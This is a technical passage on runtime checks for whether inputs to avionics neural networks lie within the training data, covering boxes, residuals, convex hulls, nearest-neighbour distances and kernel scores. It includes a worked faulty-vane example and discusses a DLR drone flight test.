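All three values pass, and the angle of attack would also pass the ODD's limit of 20 degrees. But in still air with the wings level, a pitch of 3 degrees and a flight-path angle of 0 degrees mean an angle of attack of 3 degrees. At 70 metres per second, the air would have to be rising at about 19 metres per second to account for the remaining 15 degrees. The box therefore accepts an input unlike any in the network's training data.

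### Rotated boxes, phase boxes and derived quantities

One remedy is to rotate the box so that its sides follow the data. The developers choose new axes, each a weighted sum of the original features, and set limits along them. Principal component analysis is a standard way to find these axes. It orders directions by how much the data vary along them. If the features have comparable scales, the direction of least variation in the invented network's data will be close to pitch minus flight-path angle minus angle of attack. The rotated box will therefore be thin in that direction and reject the faulty reading.

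For four inputs, a full rotation adds 16 multiplications and 12 additions before the comparisons. This takes very little computation, but the limits are harder to review. An engineer can judge whether 25 degrees is a sensible angle of attack, but has no such intuition about 0.87 on an axis that combines three angles with a small contribution from airspeed. The original limits should also still apply, because the corners of a rotated box may extend beyond them. The formula for expected rejections assumes that the developers fixed the features before they saw the records that set the limits. If they used the same records to choose the axes, they need separate data to check the rejection rate.

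More complex shapes can fit the data more closely than boxes. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered polyhedra and zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with slanted faces, for monitoring a network's internal values. It chose boxes after comparing how difficult it is to build and store each shape, test whether a point lies inside it, and control how coarse it is.

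Another approach is to use several boxes, such as one for each flight phase. If the cruise data contain angles of attack only from 0 to 6 degrees, a cruise box will reject the reading of 18 degrees. It would still accept an angle of attack of 6 degrees with the nose 3 degrees up in level flight, although that is twice as far from the still-air relation as anything in the training data.

The software can use a phase signal to select the box. It then makes no more comparisons than before, but it depends on that signal, and the boxes must overlap so that a normal transition does not cause a rejection. Alternatively, the software can accept an input that lies inside any of the boxes. This needs no phase signal, but four boxes on four inputs take up to 32 comparisons, and an approach-like angle of attack will pass during cruise if the other inputs also fit the approach box. *Prioritizing Corners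 in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) defines a monitor with several boxes for internal values. Every training point must lie in one of the boxes, and each limit must be close to a value that some training point reached.

Dividing the data also leaves fewer records for each box. If 10,000 independent records are split evenly between four phases, each box is based on only 2,500. With five features, this raises the bound on expected rejections from 0.1% to 0.4%. A rare phase such as a go-around may have too few flights to set useful limits.

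The most direct remedy for the invented network is to check the relation itself. The developers define a residual, the amount by which an input departs from the relation:

residual = pitch attitude − flight-path angle − angle of attack

They then treat the residual as another feature, with limits of −1.5 and 1.5 degrees. For the faulty vane, the residual is 3 − 0 − 18 = −15 degrees, so the check rejects the input. This takes two subtractions and two comparisons, and the limits keep a unit and a physical meaning.

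*Conformance Constraint Discovery* (2020) generalises the idea to any linear combination of numerical attributes. In its example, a data set of daytime airline flights, arrival time minus departure time minus duration is close to zero. A model trained on these flights may rely on this relation even if nobody intended it to. An overnight flight breaks the relation because the clock restarts at midnight, so there is good reason to distrust the model's answer for that flight even though the record is correct.

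The same distinction applies in the air. The still-air relation holds only with the wings level. In level flight at a 45-degree bank and a 10-degree angle of attack, the correct pitch is about 7 degrees, so the residual is -3 degrees. If the training data contain no steep turns, a rejection is justified even though every sensor works. If the data do contain steep turns, the developers should include bank angle in the formula. Otherwise, the residual limits will have to be so wide that smaller faults go undetected. A residual also combines several sensors, so a rejection does not show which one is wrong.

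### The German Aerospace Center's flight test

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight test of such a check at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The application was an air taxi that must not land while people are on the landing site. A six-rotor drone stood in for the air taxi, and a neural network processed images from its downward-facing camera to detect people.

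Four sub-monitors checked the aircraft's state: height above the ground, speed, camera angle and position within a geofence (a permitted area on the map). The first three were simple limits written in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. The satellite receiver does not measure height above the ground, so the software subtracted the terrain elevation on a stored map from the measured altitude. Other sub-monitors computed the same four image properties as Dario and colleagues: brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. A switch treated the network's output as trustworthy only if both the state and the image passed.

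The team set the state limits using the available training data and engineering judgment. It planned to collect images from altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, since people occupy fewer pixels from higher up. It regularly flew the drone at up to 10 metres per second, and early images taken at those speeds were clear. The camera was fixed to the drone, which tilts when it accelerates, and the team estimated that this would tilt the camera by up to 10 degrees either way.

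The team used fixed limits on the image properties to remove extreme images. As a second test, it fitted a beta distribution to each property's values in the training data and chose a quantile beyond which it considered the data too sparse to trust the network. It also used a distance measure that accounts for correlations between the properties. The cut-off was a compromise, because a stricter one leaves better images but makes the detector unavailable more often.

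The twelve flights followed the same waypoints, and six of them deliberately broke at least one state limit:

| Quantity | Limits for the network | Values flown outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | 10, 15 and 80 m |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Camera angle | -10 to 10° | 45° forward and backward |

The flights produced 6,993 images. The team labelled a random sample of 587, which contained 684 objects to detect. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between its rectangle and the hand-drawn one was at least half of the total area the two covered. Across all labelled images, precision (the share of detections that were correct) was 0.74 and recall (the share of labelled objects that the network found) was 0.51. For images inside the state limits, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

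This is good evidence that the limits separated easier conditions from harder ones. However, the network still missed 13% of the objects when every monitored state value was within its limits, and in this application a missed person is the dangerous error. Torens and colleagues do not report how many correct detections the limits would have discarded, so the result does not give a false-alarm rate.

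The comparison cannot show that the limits were in the right places either. No flight took place between 50 and 80 metres, so a limit of 60 metres might have worked equally well. The flights also did not test the hardest combination within the limits, 10 metres per second at 20 metres. For a downward-facing camera, blur depends roughly on speed divided by height, which is 0.5 per second for that combination. The highest ratio among the planned combinations inside the limits was 0.25 per second, from 5 metres per second at 20 metres. This ratio would be a natural derived quantity to bound, and EASA's definition of the ODD, which Torens and colleagues quote, allows the range of one parameter to depend on another.

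On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent adhesive tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Height, speed and camera angle were all within their limits, so only the image properties could reveal the blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. Any limit between those values would have separated the two groups. Lighter blur might produce values between these two, and a sharp image of a plain surface might also contain few edges. Hartmann, Rüter and Jünger (2025), in *Ensuring Safety of Deep Learning Components Using Improved Image-Level Property Selection*, later developed a process for choosing which properties to monitor. They report that a monitor using the selected properties can filter out images that violate the ODD or that the network handles badly.

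The trial used mannequins at one airfield, in daylight and good weather, during one week in October 2022. The fixed route and the airfield's even background probably made the image properties more uniform than they would be across many landing sites. The team also did not connect the monitor to the autopilot, so the flights could not test how a rejection would affect a landing in progress.

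## Testing whether an input lies in the convex hull of the training data

A limit on the residual detects the faulty vane, but a developer must first think of the relation between the three angles. The convex hull of the training data imposes the same limit without anyone having to know the relation. The hull is the smallest convex region that contains every training point. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

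An input x lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of the training points x₁ to xₙ:

x = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ, where every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ = 1

Suppose the hypothetical network's training data contain two records at the same airspeed. In level flight, the angle of attack is 2 degrees, the pitch is 2 degrees and the flight-path angle is 0 degrees. In a climb, these values are 6, 10 and 4 degrees. Averaging the records with weights of one half each gives 4, 6 and 2 degrees, so an input with these values lies in the hull even if no training record is close to it.

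### Two ways to test membership

The check can search for the weights during flight. With 10,000 training records and four inputs, it must find 10,000 non-negative weights that satisfy five equations, one for each input and one requiring the weights to sum to 1. This is a linear program, a problem in which all equations and limits are linear. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the first phase of a linear-programming solver, which looks for any solution at all. In a common version, the solver starts with weights that violate the equations and reduces the total violation step by step. The input is inside the hull if the total violation reaches zero, and outside if the smallest possible total is above zero.

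Developers can shrink the problem beforehand by discarding training points that are weighted averages of others. Removing them doesn't change the hull, so the aircraft needs to store only the hull's corners, or vertices. Researchers are still working on faster algorithms, for example in *Spherical Convex Hull Membership* (2026). However, the number of steps can vary from one input to the next, and verifying a solver as airborne software is much harder than verifying a comparison.

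The alternative is to compute the hull's boundary before flight. The boundary consists of flat faces, and each face gives one inequality a·x ≤ b, where a·x is a weighted sum of the inputs. The developers store the numbers a and b for every face, and the check accepts an input if it satisfies all the inequalities. This takes a fixed number of multiplications and comparisons, but the number of faces can grow very quickly with the number of features. A theorem in geometry gives the largest number possible:

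| Number of features | Inequalities for a box | Most inequalities for a hull with 100 vertices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 6 | 196 |
| 4 | 8 | 4,850 |
| 6 | 12 | 152,000 |
| 8 | 16 | 3.5 million |
| 10 | 20 | 61 million |

At four bytes per number, the worst case needs about 97 kilobytes with four features and about 2.7 gigabytes with ten. Recorded data usually produce fewer faces than the maximum, but even simple data can produce many. If the only vertices are one point at each end of every axis, a hull in d features has 2d vertices and 2^d faces. That makes 16 faces with four features, 1,024 with ten and more than a million with twenty.

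*Mathematical Programming Algorithms for Convex Hull Approximation with a Hyperplane Budget* (2024) studies how to approximate a convex hull with a limited number of flat boundaries. The simplest approximation is to keep only some of the inequalities that define the hull. The resulting region contains the whole hull, so a check against it accepts every input inside the hull but also some inputs outside it.

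### Linear limits that hold throughout the hull

The main advantage of the hull is that any linear inequality satisfied by all the training points also holds everywhere in the hull. The proof takes one line. Suppose that a·xᵢ ≤ b for every training point, and let x be a weighted average of those points. Then:

a·x = α₁(a·x₁) + … + αₙ(a·xₙ) ≤ α₁b + … + αₙb = b

The inequality in the middle needs the weights to be non-negative, and the last step needs them to sum to one.

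For the invented network, both limits on the residual, -1.5 and 1.5 degrees, are linear, so they hold throughout the hull. The input from the faulty vane has a residual of -15 degrees, so it lies outside the hull, although it is inside the box.

Conversely, every point outside the hull violates at least one linear inequality that all the training points satisfy. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) describes a membership test based on this fact, which looks for a flat boundary with the new point on one side and all the training points on the other. The hull is therefore the strictest check that linear limits on the chosen features can provide. A box uses only the limits on single features, and a residual adds one more pair of limits. The violated inequality can also help engineers understand a rejection if they can interpret the combination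 of inputs in it.

Building a separate hull for each pair of features may take less computation, but it loses relations that involve three features. For example, an input might have an angle of attack of 12 degrees and a pitch of 3 degrees in level flight. The training data may well contain an angle of attack of 12 degrees with a pitch of 3 degrees (in a steep descent), an angle of attack of 12 degrees in level flight (with the nose high), and a pitch of 3 degrees in level flight (at a low angle of attack). All three pairs then pass, although the residual is -9 degrees.

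A hull is as sensitive to corrupted records as a minimum-maximum box. Suppose cleaning missed one record with an angle of attack of 90 degrees, a pitch of 5 degrees and a flight-path angle of 2 degrees. A weighted average of this record (17%) and an ordinary one with values of 3.25, 2.59 and -0.41 degrees (83%) gives 18, 3 and 0 degrees, which are the values from the faulty vane. A single bad record would therefore make the hull accept them.

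The hull also needs margins for sensor error. If each input i can be wrong by δᵢ, the developers can raise the limit b of each inequality to:

b + |a₁|δ₁ + … + |a_d|δ_d

With an error of half a degree in the vane alone, the residual limit rises from 1.5 to 2 degrees.

### Gaps and curves in the data

A hull can contain large regions without any training data. Suppose developers recorded airspeeds of 120 to 160 knots on approach and 260 to 340 knots in cruise, with nothing between. The hull runs from 120 to 340 knots, so it includes 210 knots, even though the nearest record is 50 knots away. The gap makes up 100 of the hull's 220 knots, or about 45%. With a single feature, a hull is the same as a box, and two separate intervals would be better because they would exclude the gap.

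Adding a second feature, such as altitude, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. If the approach data come from altitudes of 0 to 3,000 feet and the cruise data from 20,000 to 30,000 feet, the hull rejects 210 knots at sea level, which a box would accept. But it still accepts 210 knots at any altitude between about 5,600 and 20,400 feet. The training data contain no examples from this region, so the network's output there depends on how training happened to connect the two groups.

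Curved relations cause a similar problem. In steady level flight at a constant weight, the angle of attack, measured from the angle that gives no lift, is roughly proportional to 1/V², where V is airspeed. Suppose the training data run from 12 degrees at 60 metres per second to 3 degrees at 120. At 90 metres per second, the correct value is 5.3 degrees, but the hull also includes values up to 7.5 degrees, halfway between the two ends. At 7.5 degrees, the wing produces about 1.4 times the lift needed for level flight, so the hull includes a firm pull-up that is not in the data. Yet it excludes a gentle push-over at 5 degrees, because that point lies below the curve and the hull extends only above it. If the developers use 1/V² as the feature instead of V, the relation becomes a straight line and the problem disappears.

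Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, measured how closely a convex hull matches the true region at the German Aerospace Center. They drew 1,000 points from regions of known shape, built the hull and divided the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered, so a perfect match would score 1. The hull scored 0.488 for two separate discs and 0.338 for a banana-shaped region. More data would hardly have helped with the discs, because they fill only half of their hull. A ring with a small hole scored 0.898 even though the hull includes the hole, so a high score can hide an error that matters. In recorded collision-avoidance states, the hull accepted 54.7% of the points in a region the team had deliberately excluded.

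### Why new points fall outside in many dimensions

With many features, a hull has the opposite fault and rejects nearly everything. The reason is easiest to see by extending the ordering argument used for boxes. Suppose that n training points and one new point are independent samples from the same continuous distribution. The new point lies outside the hull of the others exactly when it is a vertex of the hull of all n + 1. Since every point has the same chance of being a vertex:

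P(rejection) = (expected number of vertices among n + 1 points)/(n + 1)

For one feature, the hull has two vertices, which gives the earlier result of 2/(n + 1). With more features, a larger share of the points are vertices.

For points spread uniformly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, a short argument shows how quickly this happens. For each training point xᵢ, draw a smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to xᵢ. Together, these smaller balls cover the hull. To see why, take any point z outside all of them. By geometry, z·xᵢ < z·z for every i. This is a linear limit that all the training points satisfy, so it must hold throughout the hull. But z itself violates it, since z·z is not less than z·z, and therefore z is outside the hull. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most one half, so it fills at most 1/2^d of the large ball:

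P(new point inside the hull) ≤ n/2^d

With 10,000 training points, the chance is below 1% in 20 dimensions and below 0.001% in 30.

Applying the same bound to each of the n points shows that the chance that any of them lies inside the hull of the others is at most n²/2^d, which is small when n is well below 2^(d/2). *On the shape of the convex hull of random points* (Bárány and Füredi, 1988) proved that the true threshold is close to 2^(d/2). As d grows, every point is almost certainly a vertex of the hull if n is somewhat below the threshold, and at least one point almost certainly is not if n is somewhat above it. In 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 10¹⁵ points.

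Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) brought this result into machine learning in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, but misstated it. They present a similar threshold as the number of training points beyond which a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull, but passing the Bárány-Füredi threshold implies only that some point lies inside the hull of the others. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019) show in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* that the hull fills a substantial share of the ball only when n is of the order of d^(d/2). Their limiting formula suggests that filling half of a 100-dimensional ball would take about 10⁹³ points, so the correction strengthens the case against hulls in many dimensions.

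A ball is an extreme case. If the training points are random corners of a d-dimensional cube, Bonnet and colleagues put the threshold for their convex hull to fill the cube at about 1.21^d points, or 240 million in 100 dimensions. But *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) shows that the required number grows at least exponentially with dimension for a broad family of distributions, including the uniform distribution on any convex body.

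Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They took features from a network that had already learned to classify photographs, selected some at random and counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images:

| Features selected | MNIST digits, 50,000 training images | CIFAR photographs, 50,000 training images | ImageNet photographs, 1 million training images |
|---|---|---|---|
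| 10 | 95% | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 52% | 21% | 26% |
| 30 | 14% | 0% | 1% |

Even with ten features, a hull check would reject 5% to 10% of ordinary images. A box bounded by the minimum and maximum of each of ten features across 50,000 independent records would reject at most 0.04% on average.

In their simulations, how hard the data were to cover depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains them. Adding dimensions around data from a 4-dimensional flat space made them no harder to cover, but data from a single curve were much harder to cover when the curve bent through many dimensions. An avionics network therefore has effectively one input fewer if one of its inputs is an exact linear combination of the others. This can cause trouble if the training data come from a simulator without sensor noise, because the data then satisfy the relation between the three angles exactly.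 The hull has no thickness in one direction, and the smallest measurement error in that direction takes a real input outside it. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls such cases, in which the input leaves the flat space altogether, "hyperpolation".

The test does not work for raw images such as those in LARD. Each image has far more pixel values than there are training images, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* points out that in this case a new point will almost never lie in the hull.

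### The dispute over extrapolation

If being outside the hull counts as extrapolation, image classifiers extrapolate on nearly every input and are still often right. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that hull membership is a poor indicator of a model's performance. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already made the point that models of high-dimensional data must extrapolate, citing a 2009 textbook.

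Some months before Balestriero and colleagues, Yousefzadeh had also found that every test image of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the hull of its training set. He also measured how far outside each image lies by finding the closest weighted average of training images. For CIFAR-10, the farthest test image was about 3,500 units from the hull. By comparison, the two most distant points of the hull were 13,621 units apart, while pairs of training images were 4,838 units apart on average and 701 at the closest. Random points would lie much farther from the hull. *Over-parameterization* (2022), which replies to Balestriero and colleagues, calls the extent of extrapolation "significant yet limited".

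The check could therefore accept inputs within a certain distance of the hull. But to accept every CIFAR-10 test image, that distance would have to be about five times the distance between the two closest training images. Such a check would probably reject random noise, but it might accept many images that the network cannot handle. Yousefzadeh warns that distances between pixel values are often not meaningful, since changing the background of a cat picture can move it a long way in pixel space without changing the right answer.

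In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) challenged the claim that test images lie outside the convex hull of the training data. He used a second network to compress the activity of a classifier's last hidden layer into a few dimensions, and most test samples then lay inside the hull. But he found that closeness to the training data predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did.

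Compressing the inputs before the test can change its result. If x is a weighted average of training points, any linear projection of x is the same average of the projected points. A linear projection can therefore bring outside points into the hull but can't push inside points out. Nonlinear methods don't guarantee that inside points stay inside. Balestriero and colleagues used eight common methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but none of the methods preserved this for every corner. So a hull test on a few compressed features may accept an input that is very unusual in a direction the compression removed.

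*Into the danger zone* (2026) studies how far a regression model can safely extrapolate and relates this to the smoothness of the function being learned. When the function becomes smoother in successive coordinates, a model can extrapolate over larger domains in those coordinates. To use such a result in an envelope check, developers would need evidence that the true function is smooth enough, which the training data alone cannot provide.

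Both sides of the dispute agree that ordinary test images lie outside the hull and that an image network is right on most of them, so nearly all rejections by a strict hull check would be false alarms. The dispute matters little for a network with four physical inputs, whose developers can measure the rejection rate directly.

### Hulls as validity regions

Researchers were using hulls to limit models long before this dispute. Statisticians have long warned of "hidden extrapolation" in regression, where each variable is within its recorded range but the combination is outside the data. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) credits Courrieu (1994) with first using the convex hull as a validity domain for feed-forward neural networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. Yousefzadeh recounts that in 1992 Barnard and Wessels attributed poor results from neural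 networks to extrapolation beyond what the networks had learned.

Researchers have since used hulls in optimisation. A program searching for the inputs with the best predicted result may settle on a region without training data, where the model wrongly predicts a good result. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* describes how Maragno and colleagues restrict the search to the hull, and notes that this takes a lot of computation when there are many training points. It also describes enlarging the hull by a margin, in response to the finding that a strict hull may be too conservative in high dimensions.

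In *Towards certification*, Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues (2024) considered convex hulls for an Airbus model that predicts how close parts of a fuselage are to structural failure. The model has 26 inputs, mainly loads and details of the manoeuvre. The team wanted to know whether its test data were close enough to the training data for the network to interpolate, and at first defined interpolation as hull membership. They rejected this test because membership took a lot of computation for a large data set, the hull could contain regions with little data, and the hull's share of the box shrank towards zero as the number of inputs grew. They measured distances to training points instead. They were checking a data set during development, when computing time is far less restricted than in flight.

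Christensen and colleagues also consider convex shapes suitable for operating domains that experts define with linear limits, but generally inadequate for domains derived from data. Scale was another difficulty. In the comparison using their full set of 622,110 recorded states of a vertical collision-avoidance system, the shape labelled as a single hull was actually a rougher one based on the records' distance from their mean.

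### When a hull is the right choice

A hull suits a component with few inputs and training data that form one connected, roughly convex region. The invented network could meet both conditions if its data came from one aircraft configuration and covered the speed range without gaps. Having few inputs is not enough by itself, as the airspeed example shows, and neither is having a convex region. Christensen and colleagues also tested a hull on a convex region in five dimensions, where its only possible error is rejecting valid points. With 1,000 training points, the hull's average precision (maximum 1) was 0.632, compared with 0.988 for a convex region in two dimensions.

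Before choosing a convex hull check, developers can estimate how often it would falsely reject inputs and look for gaps in the data inside the hull. To estimate false rejections, they can leave out one flight at a time, build the hull from the others and check whether the omitted flight stays inside. If 12 of 100 flights leave the hull, about 12% of similar new flights will probably leave it too. To find gaps, they can generate random points inside the hull and measure the distance from each to the nearest training record. Where the distances are large, they should collect more data, divide the hull or test the network thoroughly. They can also restrict the hull to the operational design domain (ODD) by adding the ODD's specified limits to the inequalities that define the hull.

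Even when a hull fits, a box with one or two residuals may be the better check to install. For the invented network, the box and the residual need ten comparisons, and an engineer can explain every limit. A hull might need thousands, most of them with no obvious physical meaning. The hull is still useful during development because it can reveal linear relations that nobody had noticed. If inputs that pass the box repeatedly violate the same few hull inequalities, the developers can look for a physical reason for those inequalities and, if they find one, add them to the box.

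## Measuring the distance to the nearest training examples

A convex hull can accept an input that is far from every training record, such as the airspeed of 210 knots in the gap between the approach and cruise data. A nearest-neighbour check measures the distance from the input to the nearest training example stored on the aircraft, and rejects the input if that distance is too large. The accepted region can have holes, bends and separate parts, and nobody has to describe its shape beforehand.

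### Choosing the scales and the number of neighbours

The developers first choose a scale sᵢ for each feature i, so that degrees and metres per second become comparable. In flight, the check computes the distance from the input x to each stored example y:

d(x, y) = √[((x₁ − y₁)/s₁)² + … + ((x_d − y_d)/s_d)²]

The check measures the distance from the input to each stored training example and rejects the input if the k-th smallest distance exceeds a threshold t. With k = 1, the accepted region consists of balls of radius t, one around each stored example. Memory and computing time grow with the number of examples.

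*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies the same rule to images. It takes each image's set of values from a late layer of the network, scales the set to length one, and compares these sets rather than pixels. The distances depend on what the network has learned, so developers who retrain it also have to replace the stored examples and the threshold.

The scales decide which differences count. Without them, changing the unit of airspeed from metres per second to knots would nearly double its weight. A common choice is to divide each feature by its range in the training data. For the invented network, the ranges are 29 degrees for angle of attack, 40 for pitch and 27 for flight-path angle. The input from the faulty vane has a residual of -15 degrees, which is 13.5 degrees beyond anything in the training data. Its scaled distance from the nearest training record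 is therefore at least:

13.5/√(29² + 40² + 27²) ≈ 0.24

A threshold of 0.2 would reject this input, but only narrowly. If the vane read 12 degrees instead of 18, the distance could be as small as 0.13 and the check might accept it. Dividing by the full ranges makes a departure from the still-air relation look small, because the training data spread much further in other directions. A nearest-neighbour check can detect a departure from a relation that nobody has specified, but it works much better if the developers add the residual as a feature and divide it by its own training range of 3 degrees. The reading of 18 degrees is then at least 4.5 units from every record.

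Some features, such as angles, need more than rescaling. Christensen and colleagues treat the bearing to the other aircraft as an ordinary number in their work on collision avoidance, so bearings of -179 and 179 degrees count as far apart although they differ by only 2 degrees. Replacing the angle with its sine and cosine would avoid this.

A larger k makes the check less sensitive to bad records. With k = 1, a corrupted record with an angle of attack of 90 degrees makes the check accept inputs close to that record, but not everything between it and the valid data, as a box or hull would. With k = 5, a single bad record has almost no effect. But a recorder that takes ten samples a second can supply all five neighbours from a half-second sensor fault on one flight. A better rule would count at most one neighbour from each flight. A large k also makes the check reject rare conditions. If only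 three flights came near the stall, a check that requires neighbours from five flights will probably reject that region, even though the network had some examples from it.

### Setting the threshold with held-out flights

Developers can set the threshold by split-conformal calibration, which limits how often the check rejects ordinary inputs. They divide the flights into one group that supplies the stored examples and another, the calibration set, that they use only to set the threshold. Each calibration flight's score is the largest distance it reaches from the stored examples.

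Suppose the five highest scores among 19 calibration flights are 0.13, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20 and 0.31. To reject at most 10% of new flights, the developers set the threshold at the 18th lowest score, 0.20. A comparable new flight scores above 0.20 only if it ranks in the top two of the 20 flights, and the chance of that is 2/20, or 10%, by the same ordering argument as for the box.

For n calibration flights and a permitted rejection rate α, the threshold is the score with this rank, counted from the lowest and rounded up:

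(1 − α)(n + 1)

The rank cannot exceed n, so a target of 1% needs at least 99 calibration flights and a target of 0.1% at least 999. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general form of this guarantee, which holds for any score. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) states two conditions. The new case and the calibration cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The developers must also fit the score without using the calibration set, so they must choose the scales and k before looking at the calibration flights.

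Some methods don't use a calibration set. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), for example, sets the threshold from the distances between the reference examples. More of the data can then serve as reference examples, but the ranking argument no longer guarantees the rejection rate.

The guarantee also holds only on average. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes that it does not hold for one fixed calibration set or within a subgroup. With 19 calibration flights and a target rejection rate of 10%, about one calibration set in twenty would give a threshold that rejects more than 23% of new flights. With 99 flights, the 23% falls to about 15%. If one flight in ten is in winter and the rest are in summer, a check could reject 5% of summer flights and 55% of winter flights and still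 meet its 10% target.

When calibrating the threshold, developers must hold out whole flights rather than single records, as in testing. Suppose consecutive records are 0.005 apart in scaled distance. If developers hold out single records, almost every one will have a stored neighbour within 0.005, and calibration might give a threshold of 0.01. If the records of a new flight are typically 0.1 from the stored data, the check will then reject nearly the whole flight.

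*Explainable Machine Learning for Punching Shear and Post-Failure Integrity*, a structural engineering paper, similarly keeps all test specimens from one source together, and it computes the scales from the training part alone. However, it sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances between training specimens. These specimens can have close neighbours from their own source, so more than 5% of the specimens from a new source may fall outside the threshold.

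Calibration limits how often the check rejects inputs like those in the calibration set, and therefore how often it raises false alarms on them, but it does not limit missed detections.

### What closeness guarantees

Being close to a training example limits the network's error only if neither the network nor the true answer can change quickly. Let f(x) be the network's output and Ω(x) the true answer, as before. Suppose that f changes by at most L₁ per unit of scaled distance and Ω by at most L₂. These limits are called Lipschitz constants. Let y be a training example at distance r from x, where the network's error is e. Going from f(x) to Ω(x) by way of y takes three steps:

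|f(x) − Ω(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(y)| + |f(y) − Ω(y)| + |Ω(y) − Ω(x)| ≤ L₁r + e + L₂r

The error at x is therefore at most e + (L₁ + L₂)r.

Suppose the invented network outputs a small correction to the elevator angle, with e = 0.3 degrees, L₁ = 2, L₂ = 1 and r = 0.2. The error is then at most:

0.3 + (2 + 1) × 0.2 = 0.9 degrees

If the tolerance is 1 degree, the bound allows any distance up to (1 − 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.23. The calibrated threshold of 0.20 would then keep the error within tolerance for every accepted input, provided that no stored example has an error above 0.3 degrees. When the calibrated threshold is larger than the bound allows, the developers have to lower it and reject more inputs, or improve the data.

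The error e must be measured against the true answer, but recorded answers can be wrong. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) adds a constant for the largest such error to a similar bound. If the recorded answers could be wrong by up to 0.1 degrees, the bound in the example would rise from 0.9 to 1.0 degrees.

Developers can compute an upper limit for L₁ because they have the network's weights. A simple method is to multiply the maximum factors by which each layer can amplify a change in its input, but the result is often far too high. With L₁ = 20 instead of 2, the bound in the example becomes 4.5 degrees, which is of little use.

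L₂ is harder because the true answer is known only at the recorded points. If two examples 0.1 apart have answers that differ by 0.05 degrees, then L₂ is at least 0.5, but it could be much larger somewhere between the recorded points, however many pairs are checked. Aerodynamic quantities, for example, can change abruptly near the stall. If the right answer switches from "climb" to "descend" at some boundary, as it can in collision avoidance, no finite L₂ exists. A developer may be able to derive a limit from physics when the quantity is smooth and well understood, but may then not need a network to learn it.

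### A trusted region around the training data

*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses this kind of bound to define a region where networks can be trusted to predict how a robot will move in response to a command. A planner then looks for routes that stay in that region.

They estimated one constant L for the error f − Ω instead of finding L₁ and L₂ separately. L can be much smaller than L₁ + L₂, because the slopes of the network and the true function partly cancel if training has gone well. If L were 1 in the example above, the bound would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 degrees.

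To estimate L, they sampled many batches of point pairs, calculated the slope of the error between the points in each pair, and kept the steepest slope from each batch. They fitted a distribution with a finite upper limit to these maxima and set L to the estimated limit plus a margin for uncertainty in the fit. They chose the margin so that the estimate would be high enough with a probability of 97.5%, though this figure is exact only as the batches become infinitely large. Their planner needed three such constants, and the probability that all three estimates were high enough was about 93%.

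The trusted region was a union of balls around every training point except those where the network's error was unusually large. Excluding these points is a useful addition to an envelope check because it takes the network's errors into account.

In one simulation, the network learned the motion of a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. Six numbers described its state and six described the command. The bound on the error was 0.134, in a combined measure of position and attitude, and across 100 runs the aircraft stayed well within it, at about 0.01 or less from its planned path. With a planner that ignored the trusted region, the largest deviation in a run averaged more than 10. But the method needed nine million training examples from a small region around hovering flight, and another million to estimate the constants.

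The method also assumes that the true system always gives the same answer for the same input. If turbulence causes two identical inputs to have different answers, the slope between them is infinite. The estimate also needs independent samples of the true answer throughout the region, which a simulator can provide but a set of recorded flights usually cannot. For avionics, the method therefore best suits a network that replaces an existing calculation, because developers can compute the true answer at any point.

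A later paper, *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021), tightens the bound by using whichever training point gives the lowest value, even if it is not the nearest. With L = 1, a point at distance 0.2 with an error of 0.3 gives a bound of 0.5, while one at distance 0.25 with an error of 0.05 gives 0.3.

### Kernel checks

Without a credible value for L₂, a developer can still use closeness to measure how well the data support an input. A kernel check puts a smooth bump, called a kernel, around each stored example. It combines the heights of all the bumps at the current input and accepts the input if the result is high enough, so many moderately close examples can count as much as one very close one.

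Christensen and colleagues developed a check of this kind for deriving an operational design domain (ODD) from recorded data. Each bump has height 1 at its own record and falls off as a Gaussian curve. If the heights at an input x are α₁ to α_N, the combined score is:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_N)

For example, two bumps of height 0.5 give a score of 0.75. The score never exceeds 1, and the check accepts x if the score reaches a threshold.

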